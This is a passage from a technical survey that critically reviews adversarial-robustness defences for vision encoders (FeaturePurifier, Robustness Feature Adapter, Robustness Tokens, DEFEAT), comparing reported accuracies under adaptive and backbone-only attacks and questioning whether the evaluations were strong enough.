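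Some of PatchShift's benefit could come from smoothing, since it combines eight maps and then applies a 3 × 3 filter. Running the filter on an unshifted map would show how much. Similar tests could compare random noise with attacked copies as training data for the purifier, or remove the second loss term. Khan and Krawczyk report neither, so it is unclear how much the second loss term contributes to the clean scores.

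### Attacks that include the defence

Khan and Krawczyk separately tested an adaptive attack computed through the whole defence. It sends gradients through the purifier, approximates the gradient of the shift and averages over ten random shifts at every step, a common way to attack randomised defences. The next table compares it with the PGD-20 attack above and with single-step FGSM, all at 8/255.

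| Dataset and measure | FGSM | PGD-20 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD, image AUROC | 78.2 | 76.2 | 67.1 |
| VisA, image AUROC | 73.3 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| MPDD, image AUROC | 61.6 | 59.4 | 55.4 |
| MVTec-AD, PRO | 72.5 | 64.4 | 64.9 |
| VisA, PRO | 81.7 | 72.1 | 79.1 |
| MPDD, PRO | 57.3 | 59.2 | 52.1 |

The defence did not collapse the way the guided denoiser did. But the adaptive attack was weaker than ordinary PGD in three of the six rows, by 7 points for localisation on VisA. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the simpler attack, so a well-optimised adaptive attack should never do worse. This one probably missed stronger perturbations. Robustness is therefore no higher than the lowest score in each row, and may be lower.

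Khan and Krawczyk conclude that the adaptive test rules out gradient masking. They also cite the gradual decline in image AUROC as the PGD budget grows, to 67.0% on MVTec-AD and 54.3% on VisA at 16/255. But the gradients in that experiment do not pass through the defence, so the results cannot show whether the defence masks them. They did not run AutoAttack because it is designed for classifiers, and they argue that adapting it would require the same probe. That argument does not apply to AutoAttack's gradient-free Square Attack, which could be adapted to query the detector's actual anomaly score.

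The scores are much higher when the attack is limited by the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. With a limit of 64/255, image AUROC is 93.6% on MVTec-AD, 84.3% on VisA and 73.3% on MPDD. Khan and Krawczyk attribute these high scores to the weaker attack. Spread over the roughly 600,000 colour values of a 448 × 448 image, the limit allows a root-mean-square change of less than a tenth of one brightness level, compared with up to 8 levels in the main test.

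The choice of attack also affects the comparison with PatchGuard, a vision transformer adversarially trained on the full set of normal images. Under PGD-20 on MVTec-AD, PatchGuard reaches 68.3% image AUROC and the few-shot detector 76.2%. PatchGuard has no added module, so PGD through the trained network already attacks its whole defence. The comparable score for the few-shot detector is therefore the 67.1% it reaches under the adaptive attack, which is slightly below PatchGuard's. PatchGuard is also ahead under PGD-20 on the other two datasets, with 75.8% on VisA and 70.6% on MPDD. The few-shot detector's result on MVTec-AD is still good, since it comes close to PatchGuard with four images and a frozen encoder.

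### Could the purifier remove real defects?

FeaturePurifier's training data contains no defects. The target in every training pair is a normal feature, and the second loss term protects only the clean features of normal products. The purifier might therefore shift the features of a real scratch towards normal, as it would for an attack.

*Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervision* (2021) points out that different clean images can have the same attacked version. Here, an attacked patch from a normal product and an untouched scratch could have nearly the same feature. Every such feature in training came from a normal patch, so the loss favours correcting both towards normal.

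On clean MVTec-AD images, the defended detector ranks defective products as accurately as the undefended detector does, so the purifier cannot be erasing most defects in those images. Perhaps real defects and attacks usually change the features in different directions, although the loss does not ensure this.

The MPDD results are less reassuring, since the defence lowers clean PRO from 90.5% to 84.4% with four normal pictures. That average drop of 6.1 points over six categories totals about 37 points, and white brackets may account for much of it. The defended detector's clean PRO on white brackets is 90.4% with one normal picture but 61.4% with four. The purifier may be removing defects in this category, but the scores vary widely between random seeds and PatchShift was also active. Khan and Krawczyk don't report the undefended scores for individual categories that are needed to check this.

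AUROC also may not reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the purifier halved every distance, AUROC would stay the same, but a scratch's score could drop from 0.30 to 0.15, below a threshold of 0.2. A factory would have to set its threshold again with the purifier in place. Measuring the distance from real defects to the memory bank before and after purification would show how far the module moves them.

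When an attacker hides a real defect, its features lie close to the memory bank, where the second loss term trains the purifier to change nothing. The training attacks include no such cases because they use normal images, which have no defects to hide, so the attacks only raise anomaly scores. The purifier is therefore better prepared to remove false defects than to recover hidden ones. The published results combine both kinds of attack, and separate results for normal and defective images would show whether the gain comes mainly from fewer false alarms.

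### Why does the smallest encoder do best?

Khan and Krawczyk repeated the MVTec-AD test with two larger DINOv2 models. They widened the probe and purifier to match each model's features and kept the other settings the same. The scores are for the full defence under PGD-20 at 8/255, with k = 4.

| Encoder | Weights (millions) | Numbers per feature | Image AUROC (%) | PRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
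| ViT-S | 22 | 384 | 76.2 | 64.4 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 768 | 68.0 | 51.3 |
| ViT-L | 304 | 1,024 | 69.8 | 46.1 |

They suggest that larger encoders amplify small changes to the input because they have more layers. Depth cannot explain the difference between ViT-S and ViT-B, which both have 12 layers. ViT-L has 24 layers, yet its image AUROC is slightly higher than ViT-B's. Greater width might also amplify an attack, but they do not compare how much the attack distorts the features of the three encoders.

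The purifier itself may be part of the cause. Its number of weights grows with the square of the feature length, from 0.3 million for ViT-S to 1.2 million for ViT-B and 2.1 million for ViT-L, while the number of training images stays at four. The larger purifiers could be overfitting, or they might need different training settings.

The larger encoders may also have been worse at this task before any attack. Khan and Krawczyk note that AnomalyDINO found ViT-S features the best for clean images too, and say that the gap widens under attack. But they do not report clean or undefended scores for the larger models in this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the gap existed before the attack and how much comes from the attack or the purifier.

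## Robustness Feature Adapter and Robustness Tokens: training for stable features

The Robustness Feature Adapter and Robustness Tokens both work inside the encoder, whereas FeaturePurifier corrects features after they leave it. The adapter is a small network placed between two layers and trained on attacks made directly on the features. Robustness Tokens adds ten learned vectors to the input of a frozen transformer. Both do well against attacks computed on the backbone alone. When the attack is also computed through the adapter, an ordinary backbone loses nearly all of this protection. Robustness Tokens has not been tested in the equivalent way.

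### Attacking features instead of pixels

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*, set out to make adversarial training cheaper. (They are a different team from the one behind CeTaD.) A ten-step PGD attack on the pixels needs ten forward and backward passes through the whole network for every batch of training images. Wu and colleagues start the attack at an intermediate layer g. The image passes through the first g layers once, which gives a feature z, and PGD then changes z itself:

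z_{t+1} = z_t + α · sign(∇L(z_t, y))

Each step runs only the layers after g. The change can be larger than a pixel budget would allow because people don't see the features. The step size α is a fraction η of the average magnitude of the features in the batch. If that average is 0.4 and η is 0.035, each step moves a coordinate by 0.014, and ten steps move it by at most 0.14.

The adapter sits at a later layer d, so it receives features that the attack has already disturbed. By default, g is 3 and d is 4. In the frozen mode, training updates only the adapter's weights. In the joint mode, training alternates between updating the adapter alone and updating the adapter and backbone together.

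Most of the tests use WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The next table shows how the starting point of the training attacks affects the frozen mode, with the same relative budget at each layer. Training did not include ReColor, an attack that shifts an image's colours.

| Training attacks start at | Seconds per batch | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | ReColor (%) |
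|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1.187 | 94.3 | 97.6 | 93.8 | 77.8 |
| Layer 1 | 1.184 | 94.4 | 97.1 | 92.9 | 74.1 |
| Layer 2 | 0.745 | 92.6 | 71.2 | 67.5 | 61.8 |
| Layer 3 | 0.444 | 94.1 | 39.5 | 37.8 | 29.2 |

Training from layer 3 cuts the time by 63% but also removes more than half of the accuracy under attack. These "layers" are presumably whole stages, since skipping three layers of a 28-layer network would save far less time. Wu and colleagues argue that a disturbance of the same relative size does less harm when it starts later, so the adapter trains against weaker attacks. In their main tests, training from layer 3 reaches 93.1% under PGD instead of 39.5%, probably because they used a larger step, which takes no extra time (η = 0.035 for layer 3, compared with 0.01 for layer 1).

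### Splitting a feature into two parts

Wu and colleagues start from the idea that classifiers rely on two kinds of features. Robust features keep their meaning under attack. Non-robust features also help to classify clean images, but a small perturbation can reverse them. During training, the adapter therefore contains two autoencoders, one to extract a robust part z_R from the feature at layer d and one to extract a non-robust part z_N. Each part then goes through its own copy of the backbone's remaining layers. The loss has three terms:

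1. The robust part must lead to the correct class for both clean and attacked images.
2. The non-robust part must lead to the correct class for clean images. For attacked images, it must lead to the wrong class that the undefended backbone predicts.
3. A triplet loss pulls the robust parts of a clean image and its attacked copy together, and pushes them away from the non-robust parts.

The triplet loss is

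max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + τ, 0)

where a is the robust part of the clean feature, p the robust part of the attacked feature, n a non-robust part, and τ a margin. If p is 0.6 from a, n is 1.0 from a and τ is 0.5, the loss is 0.1. It reaches zero once n is at least 0.5 farther away than p. After training, the developer discards the non-robust autoencoder and both copies of the later layers. The remaining autoencoder passes z_R on to the backbone.

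This loss rewards stability by comparing the adapter's outputs with one another. It has no term that compares them with the backbone's own clean features, so it doesn't directly reward restoration. Some restoration still occurs, at least in the final predictions. The robust part's predictions for attacked images have a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.95 with the backbone's predictions for the clean images, and this range includes attacks not used in training.

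Most of the effect comes from the first term. With that term alone, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD is 91.4%, compared with 93.1% for the full loss. The other terms matter more for unfamiliar attacks. They raise accuracy under DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, from 62.0% to 70.8%. Adding the triplet loss without the second term lowers clean accuracy from 94.8% to 89.8%.

### Robust overfitting

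After a certain point in adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. This problem is called robust overfitting, and ordinary training mostly avoids it. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the network memorising non-robust features late in training, and the adapter's second path is meant to prevent this memorisation.

The evidence is a pair of training curves on CIFAR-10. One is for TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions for clean and attacked images. Its error on attacked test images began to rise after epoch 105. The other is for the adapter with a frozen backbone, which converged in about 25 epochs. Training continued to epoch 50, and the adapter's test error was still falling then.

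Fifty epochs is twice what the adapter needed to converge, but TRADES had not started to overfit by then either. The two methods also compute their training attacks differently. TRADES attacks the network it is training, so the attacks change whenever the weights do, whereas the adapter's attacks use gradients through the backbone alone. If the backbone is frozen, those attacks don't change as the adapter learns. The adapter then trains on a nearly fixed set of disturbed features, which is closer to ordinary supervised training and makes the absence of robust overfitting less surprising.

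The result would also be weaker evidence if the test attacks used to plot the curve were computed without the adapter, because the curve could then keep improving even while the whole system became easier to attack. A run of at least 150 epochs, with test attacks computed through the adapter, would test the claim much better.

### Accuracy with the adapter in the attack

Wu and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who can download the backbone but cannot access the adapter, which they suggest encrypting. They also test attacks through the complete system. The next table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 for PGD and AutoAttack. CW, the Carlini and Wagner attack, searches for a perturbation with a small Euclidean length. The last two backbones were adversarially trained before receiving an adapter, and the last also trained on images from a diffusion model.

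| Backbone and defence | Attack computed through | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no adapter | Backbone | 95.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, with adapter | Backbone only | 93.8 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 46.5 |
| Ordinary, with adapter | Backbone and adapter | 93.8 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 22.9 |
| PGD-trained, no adapter | Backbone | 85.7 | 56.0 | 48.4 | 7.5 |
| PGD-trained, with adapter | Backbone and adapter | 84.1 | 53.6 | 51.6 | 53.8 |
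| Trained with diffusion images, no adapter | Backbone | 92.9 | 74.7 | 67.9 | 5.4 |
| Trained with diffusion images, with adapter | Backbone and adapter | 92.1 | 73.7 | 72.2 | 33.4 |

On the ordinary backbone, accuracy under PGD drops from 93.1% to 5.3% when the attacker includes the adapter in the attack. Wu and colleagues accurately describe this as falling back to the robustness of the backbone. It also means that an adapter on a non-robust backbone gives almost no protection unless it stays secret. Results on CIFAR-100 are similar, with accuracy of 8.5% under PGD and 4.7% under AutoAttack.

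Some of the results for attacks on the backbone alone are too high to be robust accuracy in the strict sense. When the adapter trains on pixel attacks, it classifies 94.3% of clean images correctly but 97.9% of images attacked with PGD. Strict robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker is always allowed to leave the image unchanged. The adapter has probably learned to infer the correct class from the attack pattern. PGD attacks the same fixed network every time and pushes each image away from its correct class, so the pattern depends on that class.

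The adapter is more useful on backbones that are already robust. Wu and colleagues report gains of about 10 to 28 points against attacks not used in training, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The largest gains in the table, under CW, need some caution. With the adapter, the PGD-trained backbone keeps 53.8% accuracy under CW, but only 32.0% under a version of PGD that limits the perturbation's Euclidean length and 27.1% under the corresponding AutoAttack. CW therefore missed harmful perturbations for many images, and the adapter seems to have made its search harder. The AutoAttack gains are smaller and more believable. With the Euclidean limit, accuracy rises from 21.9% to 27.1% on the PGD-trained backbone and from 31.1% to 40.1% on the one trained with diffusion images.

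Even these gains may be overstated. The adapter is a variational autoencoder, which normally draws random numbers as it computes its output. If it still does so at test time, the gradients are noisy, and the attacks would need to average them over several draws at each step to reach full strength.

For vision transformers, the adapter is a single transformer layer. On ImageNet, DeiT-Base with an adapter reaches 80.0% clean accuracy and 70.8% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Wu and colleagues compare the 70.8% with 69.8% for AdvXL, an adversarially trained transformer with more than three times as many weights. But they present this comparison among their tests of attackers who lack the adapter, whereas an attack on AdvXL, like one on PatchGuard, covers the whole defence. Given the CIFAR-10 results, it would be risky to treat the two figures as equivalent. The same caution applies to their tests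 of DeiT-Tiny, Small and Base, in which the adapter beats standard adversarial training at every size.

### Ten extra tokens at the input

*Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) proposes a defence against the head-free attack on DINOv2, which came from the same group. The method appends ten learned vectors r to the class token and patch tokens at the transformer's input, and training changes only these vectors. NAP-Tuning also uses learned prompts, but places them at every layer and combines them with correction networks.

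The extra tokens start as the same vectors for every image, but their effect varies because each image token draws a different amount from them in each attention step. They also take in information from the image, so from the second layer on they differ between images.

Training maximises the sum of two cosine similarities, averaged over the training images:

invariance: cos( f([r, x]), f(x) )

adversary: cos( f([r, x_adv]), f(x) )

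Robustness Tokens trains its extra tokens with two objectives. The first keeps the features of a clean image the same with and without the extra tokens. This is necessary because attention gives every token a positive weight, so an extra token always draws some attention away from the image, whereas a residual module can output zero. The second objective explicitly aims to restore the features of an attacked image by moving them towards those the original model computes for the clean one.

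The training attack is a 30-step PGD that lowers the cosine similarity between attacked and clean features. It can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, but Pulfer and colleagues also keep the signal-to-noise ratio at 40 decibels or more. This limits the root-mean-square change to about 2.6 levels, so most pixels change by much less than 8. Training uses 1,600 ImageNet photographs in 200 batches of eight. A single token corrects much of the distortion, and using more than ten brings little or no further gain.

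### Results by model and task

Each cell in the next table gives the value without the tokens, then with them. Classification values are percentage accuracy on ImageNet, and segmentation values are percentage overlap on ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes. The attacks on each task use that task's labels. The last column gives the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features under the attack used in training.

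| DINOv2 model | Classification, clean | Classification, attacked | Segmentation, clean | Segmentation, attacked | Feature similarity, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80.0 → 78.5 | 0.0 → 31.9 | 41.0 → 40.6 | 2.8 → 24.6 | 0.09 → 0.93 |
| Base | 83.4 → 83.1 | 0.0 → 50.0 | 45.1 → 45.0 | 3.1 → 23.4 | 0.05 → 0.92 |
| Large | 85.5 → 84.2 | 0.3 → 62.9 | 45.1 → 45.5 | 4.5 → 21.2 | 0.06 → 0.89 |
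| Giant | 85.2 → 85.6 | 0.3 → 63.1 | 46.6 → 47.2 | 4.7 → 23.3 | 0.12 → 0.89 |

Clean performance hardly changes. Under attack, the largest models keep about three quarters of their clean classification accuracy and the smallest about two fifths. Segmentation shows no such trend with model size, and the three larger models recover only about half of their clean score. The small model has the highest feature similarity but the lowest accuracy under attack. The similarity and accuracy columns use different attacks, and this result shows that high similarity under the training attack does not guarantee correct classification under another.

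The tokens trained on PGD also work against AutoAttack computed on the original model. With these tokens, accuracy under AutoAttack is 29.5% for the small model, 46.4% for the base model and 60.1% for the large model, each within four points of its accuracy under PGD.

For other encoders, Pulfer and colleagues report feature similarity but not accuracy. With the tokens, similarity rises from −0.02 to 0.86 in the base model of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and from 0.13 to 0.91 in the large model. In the base model of DeiT-III, a later version of DeiT, it rises from 0.16 to 0.74. These are averages over the last 100 batches of training, so the tokens had been trained on similar images and the same attack.

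Pulfer and colleagues suggest that the tokens repair "massive activations", which are a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest, found in large transformers. In a plot of one image per model, the attack shrinks these values in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP and enlarges them slightly in DeiT-III. In DINOv2, the tokens bring them back to normal. But the tokens also work in smaller models that have no massive activations, so repairing them can only be part of the explanation.

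### Secret tokens and attacks that leave them out

All these results rest on the assumption that the attacker does not have the tokens. According to a conference poster by Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2024), also titled *Robustness Tokens*, the tokens improve robustness "when kept secret". The paper still calls its attacks white-box because the attacker knows the model's weights and training data. Pulfer and colleagues do not test an attacker who knows the tokens. They acknowledge that someone could quickly train a similar set to improve an attack, but reply that the defender can vary the number of tokens and the layers where they enter.

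This variety helps less if an attack on one set of tokens also works against another. Every set is trained to reproduce the original clean features, so different sets may well have similar weaknesses. A developer could test this by training two sets from different random starting points, computing attacks using the first, and measuring the model's accuracy on those attacks when it uses the second.

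The second assumption is part of the training, because the attacked images x_adv come from the original model without the tokens. Training therefore includes no perturbations designed to withstand the defence, as with the guided denoiser.

The closest available test of this choice uses ordinary prompts. In *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) trained prompts for a frozen ViT-Base on CIFAR-10, once with attacks generated from the frozen model without the prompts and once with attacks generated from the model with them. The second method is ADAPT. Both versions in the table have prompts at every layer and a retrained patch embedding, and the two PGD columns use ten-step attacks.

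| Training attacks | Clean (%) | PGD without the prompts (%) | PGD through the prompts (%) | RayS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompts | 94.8 | 90.3 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Through the prompts (ADAPT) | 79.1 | not given | 38.3 | 43.1 |

When the training attacks leave out the prompts, accuracy looks excellent until the test attack includes them. Keeping the prompts secret would not have stopped RayS, a black-box attack that repeatedly alters the image using only the model's predicted class. It needs neither the weights nor the prompts, yet accuracy in the RayS column is only 5.1%.

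Robustness Tokens could do better than these prompts because they have to preserve the original features, whereas Eskandar and colleagues trained on class labels with a new classifier. But the tokens are at a disadvantage because they are added only at the input. Eskandar and colleagues found this to be the weakest arrangement for prompts, presumably because later layers then run exactly as before. With ADAPT training, 96 prompts at the first layer gave 18.3% robust accuracy, while 12 at each of the first eight layers gave 25.7%.

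As with NeuroShield-ViT, the tokens may correct features, or they may only disrupt an attack made for a slightly different network. Belousov and colleagues found that a plain Gaussian blur raised a small DINOv2 classifier's accuracy on PascalVOC under PGD from 0% to 88.6%, at a similar noise level of about 40 decibels. The blur had no training on attacks, although PascalVOC is an easier task than ImageNet, so the result is not directly comparable with the small model's 31.9% with tokens. Disruption alone does not explain the tokens' effect, though. They start as random vectors, and the similarity between attacked and clean features rises during training, so the learned values matter. In the dithering work, the same Geneva group also tested attackers who knew about the defence, which it had not done with the tokens.

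Computing the training attacks through the tokens would add almost no work, since training already runs a fresh attack on every batch and ten tokens barely lengthen the input. The more likely drawback is a loss of clean accuracy, which is almost 16 points lower with ADAPT than with the easier training attacks.

### Cost and the reuse of heads

The two designs differ enormously in size. The next table uses backbones of ViT-Base size where size matters.

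| | Robustness Feature Adapter | Robustness Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Added weights | 7.85 million | 7,680 |
| Training images | Full labelled dataset | 1,600, no labels needed |
| Length of training | About 25 epochs on CIFAR-10 | 200 batches of eight images |
| Attack gradients pass through | Layers after the third | Whole encoder |
| Training target | Correct class | Original clean features |

At inference, the adapter adds about 8% to the computation of DeiT-Base. Training it for 25 epochs on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, in batches of 100 at 0.444 seconds per batch, should take about an hour and a half. Training with pixel attacks would take about four hours for the same number of epochs. Pulfer and colleagues count 6,200 gradient computations to train the tokens, with 30 attack steps and one update for each of 200 batches. Each computation passes through a large encoder, but there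 are so few that the tokens probably need less computation to train than the adapter in most settings.

With a frozen backbone, the adapter works with the existing classifier, though clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 95.5% to 93.8%. It is less certain to work with other heads, because it learns only from class labels and nothing in its loss preserves the detail that a segmentation or depth head needs. The joint mode also changes the backbone, so other heads attached to it would probably need retraining.

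The tokens suit shared encoders better, because their training objectives cover the class token and patch tokens without referring to any task. However, Pulfer and colleagues trained new linear heads on the features produced with the tokens. The small losses in clean accuracy therefore show that the features still contain the information, but not that an existing head can use it. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a feature vector, which an existing head may depend on. Pulfer and colleagues had already trained heads on the original encoder for comparison, so attaching those heads to the encoder with tokens would show whether they still work, with little extra effort.

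## DEFEAT: rebuilding patch features from a fixed set of codes

The adapter and the learned tokens produce features that can take any value, so part of a small disturbance can always survive. DEFEAT, a defence for CLIP introduced by Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Discrete Latent Features Ablate Adversarial Attack*, instead replaces each patch feature with the nearest entry in a learned list. This removes a small disturbance completely if the nearest entry stays the same. At an attack budget of 4/255, DEFEAT is about 16 points more robust than prompt tuning alone. But its encoder had already been through adversarial training, and the reported attack may have been too weak to test the module properly. DEFEAT's design and figures come second-hand from Papernotes' machine-written summary of the paper.

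### How rounding erases or enlarges a disturbance

Researchers call the list a codebook and its entries codes. With codes e₁, …, e_K, vector quantisation replaces a feature z with the nearest one:

q(z) = e_k, where k = argmin_j ‖z − e_j‖

Suppose a feature has one coordinate and the codebook has two codes, 0.2 and 0.8. Values below the midpoint, 0.5, become 0.2, and values above it become 0.8.

| Clean feature | Attacked feature | Clean code | Attacked code | Change before rounding | Change after rounding |
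|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The larger disturbance vanishes, while the smaller one crosses the midpoint and grows sixfold. What matters is how far the clean feature lies from the boundary. If a is the nearest code and b is another, the smallest disturbance that makes b nearer has length

(‖z − b‖² − ‖z − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖)

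This gives 0.20 for the feature at 0.30 and 0.05 for the one at 0.45. A larger codebook can represent features more accurately, but it also brings the boundaries closer. A codebook with a single code would withstand every attack but destroy all the information. According to Papernotes, the paper does not examine codebook size in depth, so it is unclear how DEFEAT's accuracy depends on it.

Rounding also changes clean features. In the example, 0.30 becomes 0.20 even without an attack. FeaturePurifier can leave a clean feature unchanged by adding zero, but a quantiser changes every feature that does not exactly match a code. DEFEAT therefore also keeps the original image feature and uses both versions to classify.

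### From patch features to a prediction

DEFEAT's module is called PerturbShield. It contains a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder with a codebook between its two halves, and processes an image as follows:

1. CLIP's frozen image encoder, a ViT-B/32, outputs a class feature and a feature for each patch. A 224 × 224 image has 49 patches.
2. The first half of the autoencoder maps each patch feature to a new vector, and the quantiser replaces that vector with the nearest code. The second half turns the code into a rebuilt patch feature.
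3. A learned weighted sum combines the rebuilt patch features into one image vector. Each patch position has a single weight, which is the same for every image.
4. CLIP compares this vector with the text vector of each class to get one set of probabilities. It compares the original class feature with the same text vectors to get another.
5. The average of the two sets gives the final prediction.

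Chen and colleagues also considered quantising the class feature, which would need no weighted sum. But a single code would represent the whole image, so choosing the wrong one could change the answer. When the 49 patch features are quantised instead, one wrong code changes only one term in the sum.

However, an attack can disturb all the patches at once. Islam and colleagues found that in an ordinary ViT-Base, almost no patch tokens still closely resembled their clean versions after the last layer. PerturbShield takes its input at that point, so if its encoder were equally fragile, most patches could get the wrong code.

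Training adjusts the autoencoder, the codebook, the 49 weights and 16 learned vectors in the text prompt. CLIP itself stays frozen. Write v for the class feature, v̂ for the rebuilt image vector, t for the text vectors from handwritten prompts and t_s for those from the learned prompt. The loss is

L = L_class + L_VQ + 10·‖v̂ − v‖₁ + 20·‖t_s − t‖₁

L_class is the classification loss on attacked images. L_VQ penalises reconstruction error and keeps the codes close to the vectors they replace. The third term matters because CLIP's pretraining aligned the class feature with the text vectors, but a weighted sum of rebuilt patches may lie far from them. The last term stops the learned prompt from drifting too far from ordinary wording.

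According to Papernotes, training uses only attacked images. If so, v and the patch features that the autoencoder learns to rebuild also come from attacked images, and no term refers to the clean image's features, unlike in FeaturePurifier's training. Chen and colleagues say that DEFEAT substantially reduces the difference between clean and attacked representations, but rounding both to the same codes would do that even if the codes described neither well.

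### Accuracy on an encoder that was already robust

The next table gives average percentage accuracy on 11 datasets under a PGD-100 attack with random starting points and a budget of 4/255. DEFEAT and the prompt-tuning methods APT and FAP each had 16 labelled images per class.

| Method | Clean | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no tuning | 33.67 | 10.79 |
| APT | 51.08 | 20.26 |
| FAP | 50.50 | 19.82 |
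| DEFEAT | 50.98 | 36.05 |

DEFEAT matches the clean accuracy of the other tuned methods and keeps about 71% of that accuracy under attack, compared with about 40% for APT. It also performs best at a perturbation size of 1/255.

The gain is smaller on ImageNet, where 16 images per class gave 19.06% robust accuracy with DEFEAT and about 12% with APT and FAP. On variants of ImageNet that the methods had not trained on, DEFEAT averaged 10.96% under attack, about three points more than the others. With 100 images per class, its robust accuracy rose to 22.71% on ImageNet and 12.70% on the variants, while the other methods hardly improved. (Papernotes gives the ImageNet increase as 3.31 points, but its table gives 3.65.)

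All these results depend on the starting weights. DEFEAT's image encoder comes from TeCoA, the adversarial training method for CLIP. The untuned row probably uses TeCoA weights too, because in Zhang and colleagues' tests ordinary ViT-B/32 had much higher clean accuracy than that row (62.0%) but almost no accuracy under AutoAttack at a quarter of this budget.

Freezing the encoder therefore avoids adversarial training only if someone else has already trained the encoder that way. Clean accuracy also remains lower. Even after training on 16 images per class, DEFEAT reaches 50.98%, well below the 62.0% that ordinary CLIP reached without training on any, though the two experiments may differ in their details. The tests also do not show whether PerturbShield would protect an ordinary CLIP encoder, whose patch features an attack can move much further.

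### What the codebook and the second branch add

Papernotes also gives results for single image representations, without naming the dataset:

| Representation | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original class feature | 19.44 | 11.21 |
| Patch features rebuilt from codes | 17.90 | 12.90 |
| Pixels rebuilt from codes | 9.26 | 0.00 |

Rebuilding features works far better than rebuilding pixels, which distorts the image and shifts it away from CLIP's expected input. But compared with the original class feature, the rebuilt patches gain only 1.7 points under attack and lose 1.5 points on clean images. This gain is much smaller than the 16-point lead in the main results, though the dataset and training may account for some of the difference. The test has no combined score, so we can't tell from it what averaging the two branches adds.

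The text prompt probably contributes little to DEFEAT's lead. *Learning What Not to Learn*, which has the same first author, uses the same penalty on the distance between learned and handwritten text vectors. Removing that penalty lowered robust accuracy at 4/255 only from 27.48% to 27.37% on classes the method had trained on, which are the kind DEFEAT's 11-dataset averages cover. The drop was larger on classes it had not trained on, from 15.65% to 12.54%.

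PerturbShield also adds trainable weights on the image side, which APT lacks. A useful control, similar to Xie and colleagues' null block, would remove the codebook but keep the autoencoder, weighted sum and averaging. If this continuous version performed as well as DEFEAT, DEFEAT's lead would come from the extra network and its training on attacked images.

Averaging has its own weakness, because the attack can still change the original branch's output. Suppose that under attack the rebuilt branch gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and two wrong classes 0.2 each. If the original branch gives the three classes 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, the averages are 0.35, 0.325 and 0.325, and the prediction is still correct. If the rebuilt branch's output stays the same but the attack concentrates the original branch's wrong probability on one class, giving 0.1, 0.9 and 0, the averages become 0.35,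 0.55 and 0.1, and the prediction is wrong.

The ordinary cross-entropy loss depends only on the correct class's probability, which is 0.35 in both cases. PGD with this loss therefore does not favour the second case, although only the second fools the model. An attack that compares the correct class with the most probable wrong class would be a harder test of the averaged system, even if it got no useful gradient through the codebook.

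### Does rounding leave the attacker without a gradient?

According to Papernotes, quantisation should both absorb small disturbances and leave the attack without a continuous direction to follow. The exact derivative of rounding is indeed useless to the attack. In the two-code example, moving a feature from 0.45 to 0.46 leaves the output at 0.2, so the derivative is zero. At 0.5 the output jumps, so no derivative exists.

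DEFEAT's own training has to get around this problem, because otherwise the first half of the autoencoder could not learn from errors in the second. It uses a straight-through gradient, which keeps the rounding when computing the output but treats rounding as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. An attacker can use the same method. If the attack needs a higher output and the feature is at 0.45, the attacker can follow the straight-through gradient and raise the feature in small steps. Several steps have no effect on the output, but once the feature passes 0.5, the output jumps to 0.8. With many codes and coordinates, the approximate gradient can point the wrong way, so an attack may need several starting points or a smoother substitute for rounding, such as a weighted average of nearby codes.

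It is not clear whether the reported PGD attack did this. The attack formula in Papernotes includes the image and the learned text vectors but not PerturbShield. This omission is inconclusive because the formula for the training classification loss uses the same symbols, even though that loss must pass through the module. PGD is the only attack listed, and Papernotes treats robustness to attacks designed for quantisation as unknown.

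Other systems provide better evidence about quantisation itself. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked encoders that turn a whole image into a sequence of codes. They tested UniTok, which can classify images by comparing them with text, and FuseLIP, which combines images and text using codes from the TiTok encoder. They attacked each system end to end with a straight-through gradient. They also trained new versions of the encoders on attacked images with a budget of 8/255, leaving the codebooks unchanged. UniTok's figures are averages over three classification datasets, and FuseLIP's cover two classification and two retrieval datasets.

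| System | Encoder | Clean (%) | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTok | Original | 84.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UniTok | Adversarially trained | 77.8 | 65.1 | 50.1 |
| FuseLIP | Original | 77.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| FuseLIP | Adversarially trained | 72.2 | 55.2 | 38.3 |

Every system in the table quantises its features, but the original versions have almost no robustness. Both versions use the same codebooks, so the improvement comes from training the encoder.

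Bhagwatkar and colleagues also counted how many codes changed under attack. In FuseLIP with the original encoders, even attacks that failed to fool the model changed an average of 125 or 126 of the 128 codes, depending on the model's size. So the disturbances were pushing features across the boundaries between codes. After adversarial training, the codes were stable.

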